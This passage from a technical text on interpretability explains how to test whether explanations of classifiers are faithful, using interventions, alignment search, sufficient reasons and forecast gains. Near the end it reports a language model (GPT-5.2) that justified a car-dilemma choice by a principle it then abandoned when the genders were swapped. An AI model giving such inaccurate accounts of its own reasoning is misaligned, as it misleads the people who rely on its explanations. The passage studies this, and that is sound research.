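| Parallel | {earth} stays off; score 2 | the other three stay on; score 5 | {earth, orbit, launch} stays off; score 7 |
| General-first | {earth} stays off; score 2 | the other three switch off; score 0 | {earth, orbit, launch} switches on; score 8 |
| Specific-first | {earth} switches on; score 5 | the other three stay on; score 5 | {earth, orbit, launch} stays off; score 7 |

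An explanation that lists the active concepts and their contributions can be faithful to any of these networks. But the statement "the network recognised {earth} first and used it to recognise {earth, orbit}" is true only of the general-first network. A similar statement about FoCA-CBM's general and specific attributes would be false, because its later attribute layer does not receive the earlier attributes. The corrective interventions described earlier do not test whether a network uses one concept to recognise another, because they measure the final label.

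With soft activations, the tester can check whether each general concept stays at least as active as the concepts below it after each intervention. The activations must be on comparable scales, such as probabilities. The tester should report the share of interventions that break this order, and the same share for pairs of unrelated units.

If the aim is only to test the effect on the label, switching on a concept together with all the more general ones is better. Switching on both {earth} and {earth, orbit} in the empty document gives a score of 5 in all three networks and leaves the units in a state that a real document could produce.

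### Dormant pathways

The mapping is harder to choose if a concept is spread over several units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search for this case. The method rotates a layer's coordinates so that a variable can correspond to a combination of units. A program adjusts the rotation until swaps along the new coordinates match the causal model as closely as possible. Because the program searches for a mapping that passes the test, it may find one that passes for the wrong reason.

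*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how an intervention can make a network behave as if a concept had changed, but do so by activating a pathway that is normally dormant.

Suppose unit u is 1 if a document contains "earth" and "orbit", and −1 otherwise, but has no connection to the output. Unit v is 0 for every document, but setting it to 1 would produce the label Space. The network normally computes the label from other units. The table shows the effect of swapping values from d2 into the gardening article.

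| What the tester swaps | u | v | Label of the gardening article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 0 | not Space |
| u alone | 1 | 0 | not Space |
| v alone | −1 | 0 | not Space |
| The sum of u and v | 0 | 1 | Space |

The sum is −1 for the gardening article and 1 for d2. To raise the sum by 2 while changing both units equally, the program adds 1 to each. This activates v, which no document activates. The label changes as the lattice predicts, although neither u nor v affected the original decisions.

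Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that reasonable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the interventions. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, summarise part of the reply as saying that a genuine representation may lie partly in directions that later layers do not use.

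For example, a network might set two units to 1 when a concept is present and to −1 when it is absent, but use only the first to calculate the label. Swapping their sum changes both units. The change to the second has no effect, but the intervention is not misleading, because swapping the first unit alone has the same effect on the label. In the dormant example, neither unit has any effect alone, so testing the units separately distinguishes the two cases. Makelov and colleagues do not reject such interventions, but ask for more evidence that the chosen combination is faithful.

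### Mappings that fit any algorithm

A rotation is a fairly restricted mapping. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens without this restriction. They allowed any reversible function that converts a layer's values into new coordinates, so that a tester can swap some coordinates and convert the result back. They proved that one can then match any network to any algorithm for the same task if five conditions hold:

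- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite.
- Different inputs always produce different values in every layer.
- Every layer has some set of values that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to represent the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Under the second condition, the internal values identify the input, so a sufficiently flexible mapping can calculate the lattice score even if the network never does. The third condition ensures that, after a swap, the mapping can find internal values that produce the required label.

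The experiments show that such mappings can also be learned, even for networks that do not solve the task. In one task, the network must decide whether the objects in one pair have the same relation, equal or unequal, as those in the other. A flexible mapping reached over 80 percent interchange accuracy on a network with random weights. In another task, language models must name the person who receives something in a short sentence. Flexible mappings reached 100 percent on untrained models, while linear mappings came close to that only on trained ones.

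The theorem proves that a matching function exists, not that a program could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, interchange accuracy was low. For a lattice, the tester should fit the mapping on some documents and test it on others whose headers, sources and unrelated words differ. Repeating the fit on a network with random weights would show how much of the score comes from the mapping alone.

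The danger is greatest for lattices extracted after training. If a network is designed with one unit for each concept, the tester can swap those units directly and does not have to fit a mapping. This is an advantage of building the lattice into the network, although the units can still fail the test.

Later papers disagree on whether restricting the mapping to linear functions solves the problem. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) stated that no large pretrained language model was known to represent a causal variable non-linearly, which would make the restriction reasonable. *Parasite Features* cites growing evidence of non-linear representations, and Sutter and colleagues also show that linear mappings can find features that the network does not use.

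They start with an imaginary language model that correctly chooses between "is" and "are". They add a unit that records whether the subject is male or female but doesn't affect anything later in the model. A linear mapping can combine this unit with the direction that controls the verb. Swapping values from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then changes "is" to "are", as if the model used gender to choose the verb. Unlike in Makelov and colleagues' example, the model normally uses the direction that controls the verb, so the result may look more natural.

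The same thing happened in real models. Sutter and colleagues found a mapping that made the model Pythia-1B appear to choose singular or plural verbs by gender. Another mapping, for Llama 3.1 8B, appeared to locate the carried 1 in two-digit addition, as in 27 + 64. But removing the two dimensions that this mapping used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Removing random pairs left it at 99.12 percent on average.

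The drop is slightly larger than for random dimensions, but very small for a supposed carry. About 45 percent of pairs of final digits require a carry, so losing it should cause many errors. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of a model can sometimes compensate for a removed component, and that the model may still represent the carry non-linearly.

In their second check, they set the two dimensions to many values and recorded the output for each. For a genuine feature, inputs with singular subjects lay in the region that produced singular verbs, and inputs with plural subjects lay in the region that produced plural verbs. For false features, both groups lay in a region where the output did not change, and moving from one group towards the other stayed within that region. A tester can make the same plot for a concept unit and a direction found by distributed alignment search.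 Before any intervention, documents with the concept should lie where the network behaves as the lattice predicts.

### Networks with a planted mechanism

Before using one of these tests on an unfamiliar network, a tester can try it on hand-written networks, whose mechanisms are known. The table shows three such networks, tested on documents A and B. The last column gives the share of labels that stay the same when the two documents exchange header values.

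| Planted rule for Space | Agreement with the lattice | Interchange accuracy for S | Labels unchanged by header swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2·S is at least 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2·S + 2·h is at least 1 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 2·h is at least 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Agreement cannot distinguish the three networks, even though the third does not use the lattice. Both interventions rank them correctly. A test that gave the third network a high score would be unsuitable for a network whose mechanism is unknown.

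Geiger and colleagues did this for a task that compares two pairs of objects. They set the weights of a small network by hand to implement an algorithm that first computes whether the objects in each pair are equal, then compares the two answers. With three shapes and four positions, there are 81 possible inputs, so there are 6,561 combinations of base and source inputs for swapping one of the two intermediate answers, and 531,441 for swapping both from separate sources. They report that the network matched the algorithm on every intervention, and they provide code that checks this. They also trained a network of the same design. Its method was not apparent from its weights, but distributed alignment search found a rotation under which it matched the algorithm.

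A passing example shows that a test can accept a correct explanation. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) also checked whether tests reject incorrect ones. They collected ten simulated systems with agreed explanations, then altered either the system or the explanation so that the two no longer matched. They compared more than thirty measures, including agreement of outputs, similarity of internal representations and effects of interventions. Only measures based on interventions reliably separated correct explanations from incorrect ones, and only when the interventions also changed variables that the explanation left out.

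This supports swapping both S and the header value. Méloux and colleagues add that even perfect interchange accuracy does not establish causal abstraction, because it compares only the outputs, and intermediate variables may still behave differently. In a lattice network, the tester should therefore also compare the concept units and the score after each swap. For example, switching on {earth, launch} in d2 leaves the label as Space in all three networks with different wiring, but only the general-first network also switches on {earth, orbit, launch}.

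Their measure, the causal abstraction error, summarises the differences between the system and the explanation over many interventions, including ones on omitted variables. It passed every test in the benchmark and sometimes needed only 30 sampled interventions. But the same researchers designed both the measure and the benchmark, and the systems are simpler than most trained networks. A tester could also miss a rare bypass path with so few samples. If a header word occurs in 1 percent of documents, a random sample of 30 documents will miss it about 74 percent of the time.

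Planted networks for testing lattice explanations should include rare bypass paths and units that record a concept without affecting the output. A tester who plans to search for a mapping should run the whole search on these networks, including the choice of layer and the number of dimensions. If the search identifies an unused unit as part of the decision, its result on a real network needs further evidence, such as from ablating the dimensions it found.

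## Counterfactual inputs and sufficient reasons

A tester who cannot reach a classifier's internal units can still edit the input and read the new label. For this to test an explanation, the explanation has to imply something about the edited inputs. The test has four steps:

1. Write down what the explanation implies about the labels of other inputs.
2. Edit the original input to produce those inputs.
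3. Run the classifier on each one.
4. Count the predictions that hold.

Suppose the explanation for d1 is "Space because it contains earth and orbit", and a reader takes this to mean that both words are needed and together are enough. The table compares the reader's predictions with those of the scoring rule, which has a threshold of 5.

| Edit to d1 | Predicted label | Actual label |
|---|---|---|
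| Remove "launch" | Space | Space |
| Remove "earth" | not Space | not Space |
| Remove "orbit" | not Space | Space |
| Remove "earth" and "orbit" | not Space | not Space |

Three of the four predictions hold. The failed prediction is more informative than the total because it shows that d1 keeps its label without "orbit" as long as it contains "launch". The total also depends on which predictions the tester lists, so the tester should finalize the list before running the classifier. As with ablation, some edited inputs may be unlike the training data.

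Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) automate this procedure in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*. A language model splits a draft explanation into claims, plans input edits that could contradict them, and runs the explained model on the edited inputs. It then removes or rewrites the claims that failed. In their main experiment, the explained models were programs trained to play a computer game, not language models. To score an explanation, they had another language model derive five predictions from it and checked these against the game-playing program's actual moves.

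On average, 46 percent of predictions held, compared with 20 percent for the best alternative. When the language model only reflected on its draft instead of testing it, 18 percent held. Explanations from a language model without this workflow scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency, but only 14 percent of their predictions held. Kim and colleagues warn that each explanation is tested on different predictions, so a simple explanation may get an easier test.

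### Counterfactuals offered as explanations

A counterfactual can also be the explanation itself. *Why This and Not That* (2025) describes explanations of the form "Had H been true, it would have been the case that Q". For d1, one such explanation is "Had this document not contained the word 'earth', the classifier would not have labelled it Space".

If a program found this counterfactual by running the classifier on {orbit, launch}, the statement is certainly true, and running the same input again tests nothing. But a reader may infer more from it, such as that "earth" is the only word that matters. Testing that inference requires an input that was not used to produce the explanation. d1 also loses its label when "orbit" and "launch" are removed together, so the inference is wrong.

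### Sufficient reasons and minimal flips

For a small classifier, the tester can find every set of words that guarantees the label and every smallest change to the input that alters that label. Let f(x) be the label of input x, and let v be the input to explain.

- A set X of features is sufficient if f(x) = f(v) for every input x that has the same values as v on X. A sufficient reason, or abductive explanation, is a sufficient set from which one cannot drop any feature.
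- A set Y of features is a flip if changing only features in Y can produce a different label. A minimal flip, or contrastive explanation, is a flip from which one cannot drop any feature.

The features include absent words as well as present ones. The table gives both kinds of explanation for all eight possible inputs to the scoring rule.

| Words in the document | Label | Sufficient reasons | Minimal flips |
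|---|---|---|---|
| earth, orbit, launch | Space | {earth, orbit}; {earth, launch} | remove earth; remove orbit and launch |
| earth, orbit | Space | {earth, orbit} | remove earth; remove orbit |
| earth, launch | Space | {earth, launch} | remove earth; remove launch |
| earth | not Space | {no orbit, no launch} | add orbit; add launch |
| orbit, launch | not Space | {no earth} | add earth |
| orbit | not Space | {no earth} | add earth |
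| launch | not Space | {no earth} | add earth |
| none | not Space | {no earth}; {no orbit, no launch} | add earth and orbit; add earth and launch |

For d1, the intent of the most specific concept, {earth, orbit, launch}, is sufficient but redundant, since it needs only one of "orbit" and "launch". The intent of the concept that adds most to the score, {earth}, is insufficient. The intents of the two middle concepts are sufficient and have no redundant attributes. The table also shows that lattice explanations leave out reasons based on missing attributes. The gardening article is not labelled Space because it lacks both "orbit" and "launch", but an intent lists only attributes that are present. The analyst would have to add attributes such as "no orbit" to the context to express this reason.

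Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2021) showed in *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again* that sufficient reasons and minimal flips determine each other. The sufficient reasons are the minimal sets that share at least one feature with every minimal flip, and vice versa. For d1, a set that shares a feature with both {earth} and {orbit, launch} must contain "earth" and at least one of the other two words.

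The proof has two parts. If a set of fixed features shares no feature with some flip, that flip changes the label while leaving the fixed features unchanged, so they do not guarantee the label. Conversely, if the fixed features do not guarantee the label, some input agrees with the original on those features but has a different label. The features on which the two inputs differ contain a minimal flip, which shares no feature with the fixed set.

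A feature therefore belongs to some sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some minimal flip, as the survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states. A feature that belongs to neither is irrelevant to the label of that input, so an explanation that cites it as a ground for the label is wrong about the classifier's input-output behaviour.

A sufficient reason need not be one of the classifier's own rules. In the credit example from Kwuida and Ignatov, the middle-aged man with secondary education and a low salary matches the negative hypothesis {secondary education}. That hypothesis alone does not guarantee a negative result, because with a high salary he would also match a positive hypothesis. His sufficient reasons are {secondary education, low salary} and {male, low salary}. Low salary is in both, although its Shapley value was only −1/6, compared with −2/3 for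 education. The Shapley calculation removes the man's attributes but never replaces a low salary with a high one, so it does not measure how his low salary keeps him from matching the positive hypothesis.

### Computing them

For large inputs, a program can use a solver, which determines whether any input satisfies a set of logical conditions. To find one sufficient reason, the program fixes every feature at its original value and then releases them one at a time. After each release, the solver looks for an input that matches the features still fixed but gets a different label. If it finds one, the program fixes the released feature again; otherwise, the feature stays free.

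For d1, releasing "earth" allows the input {orbit, launch}, which is not labeled Space, so the program fixes "earth" again. It then releases "orbit", which stays free because "earth" and "launch" still guarantee the label. Also releasing "launch" would allow the input {earth}, which is not labeled Space either, so the program fixes "launch" again and reports {earth, launch}. If it had released "launch" before "orbit", it would have reported {earth, orbit}. An explanation that gives one sufficient reason should therefore state whether others exist.

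The relation between the two kinds of explanation also helps with computation. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), it is often faster to compute the minimal flips first and then find the smallest set that shares at least one element with each of them. The second step is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, but modern solvers can often do it.

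How far this scales depends on the classifier. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) reports efficient algorithms for a classifier given as a complete table of inputs and labels. But with the 96 keywords in Parakal and Kuznetsov's experiment, the table would have 2^96 rows, or about 8 × 10^28. For a decision tree, a program can find one sufficient reason in polynomial time, so the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the tree's size. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that a program can also find all the minimal flips in polynomial time. The complete set of sufficient reasons, however, can be exponentially large. For several other types of model, finding even one sufficient reason is computationally hard.

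Sufficient reasons are much easier to check for some lattice classifiers. Adding a word never lowers the total in the scoring rule, so a set of words guarantees the label Space exactly when a document containing only those words gets it. Each check takes one run and no solver. The JSM method needs two runs for a positive label. The first removes every unfixed attribute and checks that the document still contains a positive hypothesis. The second adds every unfixed attribute and checks that the document still contains no negative hypothesis. Parakal and Kuznetsov's lazy document classifier has no such shortcut, because adding a keyword can raise the score of a competing class.

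### Which inputs count

Whether a set of words is sufficient depends on which inputs the tester allows. Every document in the Space context contains "earth", and so does the gardening article. If the tester allows only inputs with that word, four of the eight inputs remain, and every one that contains "orbit" is labelled Space. Either "orbit" or "launch" alone is then a sufficient reason for d1's label.

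*Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2021) develops the theory of such restrictions and proves that taking a restriction into account never makes the shortest reason longer. One example is a decision tree that predicts recovery from head injuries. The tree's path for one patient had five conditions, of which four were sufficient. Excluding impossible inputs, such as a patient in two age groups at once, reduced the number needed to three.

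They also treat two reasons as equivalent if the same admitted inputs satisfy both. If every admitted document contains "earth", then {orbit} and {earth, orbit} are equivalent and have the same closure, {earth, orbit}. A lattice explanation gives the longest set of words with that closure, while a sufficient reason gives a shortest one.

Gorji and Rubin require that a reason not depend on the classifier's output for excluded inputs. This makes sense if those inputs are impossible, but "every document has earth" describes only four documents, and a new document could easily lack the word. Under this restriction, the scoring rule has the same sufficient reasons as rule B, which labels a document Space if it contains "orbit" or "launch". The test therefore cannot show that only the scoring rule needs "earth".

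Restrictions can also produce reasons that few people would recognise. In another example, a decision tree predicts whether the player using X has won at noughts and crosses, and the board has three Xs along the top row. If the tester allows only boards that legal play can produce, one sufficient reason includes none of the Xs and consists only of an O in the bottom right square and blanks in three other specific squares.

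A tester should therefore compute the sufficient reasons both with and without the restriction. If a word appears only in the reasons computed without it, the classifier's use of that word matters only for inputs that the restriction excludes. The tester then has to decide whether such inputs could occur in practice.

### Redundant conditions in decision trees

A decision tree checks one feature at a time until it reaches a label, and people usually take the path it followed as the explanation. In *On Explaining Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) compared such paths with sufficient reasons on a large set of public datasets. They trained the trees with two programs, Incremental Tree Induction (ITI) and Interpretable AI (IAI), the second of which is designed to produce interpretable trees.

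| Average over the datasets | IAI | ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Paths with at least one redundant condition | 32.1% | 46.9% |
| Possible inputs that follow such a path | 20.1% | 37.7% |

In one tree, 98 percent of possible inputs followed a redundant path. Each program took less than half a second per tree, on average, to remove the redundant conditions.

In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022), the same researchers examined 24 example trees from textbooks and papers, and every one had a redundant path. Redundancy was worse in deep trees, where one path had a length of 40 but its sufficient reasons contained only five or six features. They also proved that better training cannot always prevent redundancy. Suppose the correct label is "yes" if a document contains at least one of m words. Any tree that is always right must have a path on which the first m − 1 words checked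 are absent and the last is present, even though the presence of the last word alone is a sufficient reason.

They conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means having short explanations. Whether a redundant path is also unfaithful depends on what readers take it to mean. Suppose a tree computes the scoring rule by checking "earth", then "orbit", then "launch". For d3, its path is "earth present, orbit absent, launch present". This path records the checks exactly, so it is a faithful description of the computation. But a reader who takes it to mean that d3 is Space partly because it lacks "orbit" will wrongly expect that adding "orbit" could change the label.

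Closure can introduce a more serious redundancy. In the earlier case, it adds "earth" to the explanation of a label from rule B, which never checks that word, so the explanation is wrong under either reading. A sufficient reason would show that the tree's "orbit absent" and the lattice's "earth" are both redundant, but it would not show that, of the two words, only "orbit" was checked. A simple remedy for both explanations is to print the complete path or intent as a record of the computation and mark the conditions that are sufficient.

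### The function and the mechanism

This limitation is the main objection to using sufficient reasons to test faithfulness. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020), which defines sufficient and necessary reasons, treats a classifier as a Boolean function, a rule that assigns yes or no to every combination of yes-or-no features. Gorji and Rubin state that this line of work ignores how the classifier is implemented. The network with a direct connection from "orbit" to the total and the one without it give the same labels on all eight inputs, so they have the same sufficient reasons, even though intervening on their concept units has different effects.

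One reply is that many explanations are claims about the function, meaning which label the classifier gives each input. "Having earth and orbit is enough for the label" mentions no internal unit, and a proof that covers every input supports it more strongly than any sample of edited documents. Claims about the mechanism can also be tested through the labels. If an active {earth, orbit} unit guarantees the label Space, and the unit is active whenever both words are present, then every document with both words must be labeled Space. A single document with both words and a different label would refute the explanation, without any access to the network's internals.

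Sufficient reasons can refute a claim about the classifier's mechanism but cannot confirm it, so confirming an explanation that attributes a decision to a concept unit still requires intervening on that unit.

### Forecasts with and without the explanation

A looser test is whether an explanation helps an observer forecast the classifier's labels on similar inputs. The observer sees the original input and its label, then makes one forecast without the explanation and another with it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

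gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A gain of 1 means that the explanation makes every forecast correct, and a negative gain means that it misleads the observer.

The researchers tested 18 language models, not lattice classifiers, and each model explained its own answers. The questions came from datasets on subjects such as heart disease and income. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, served as observers. To avoid unnatural edits, the researchers took the similar inputs from the same datasets and allowed at most two features to differ. The gain was between 11 and 37 percent. Explanations by a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger.

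Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations led all five observers to the wrong forecast. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue and gave as its reason a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it made the car swerve.

The same test works for lattice explanations. Suppose the observer forecasts labels for the six inputs that differ from d1 by one or two words. Without an explanation, the observer assumes that the label stays the same and is right for two of the six. With an explanation, the observer forecasts Space exactly when the document contains all the words in one of the explanation's sets.

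| Explanation of d1 | Correct forecasts | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| {earth} | 5 of 6 | 0.75 |
| {earth, orbit} | 5 of 6 | 0.75 |
| {earth, orbit, launch} | 4 of 6 | 0.50 |
| {earth, orbit} or {earth, launch} | 6 of 6 | 1.00 |

The first two explanations get the same score for different reasons. The first is insufficient and gives the wrong forecast for a document with only "earth". The second leaves out an alternative and gives the wrong forecast for one with "earth" and "launch". A tester should therefore publish the failed forecasts as well as the gain.

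The gain also depends on the observer. Without an explanation, an observer who always forecast "not Space" would be right four times out of six, and the third explanation would then have a gain of 0. Using several observers, as the language-model experiment did, makes the result less dependent on one observer's habits.

Observers may also know the subject well enough to predict labels without using the explanation. Kim and colleagues found this problem with familiar datasets, where an evaluator can score well by predicting the correct answer instead of the model's. For a lattice classifier, the tester can replace words such as "orbit" with neutral codes such as "attribute 1", so that the observer cannot guess from their meaning.

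Taking inputs from real data again raises the question of which inputs to admit. If every available document contains "earth", the observer sees only three of the six inputs. The explanation "orbit or launch" then has a gain of 1, although it omits a word that the scoring rule requires.
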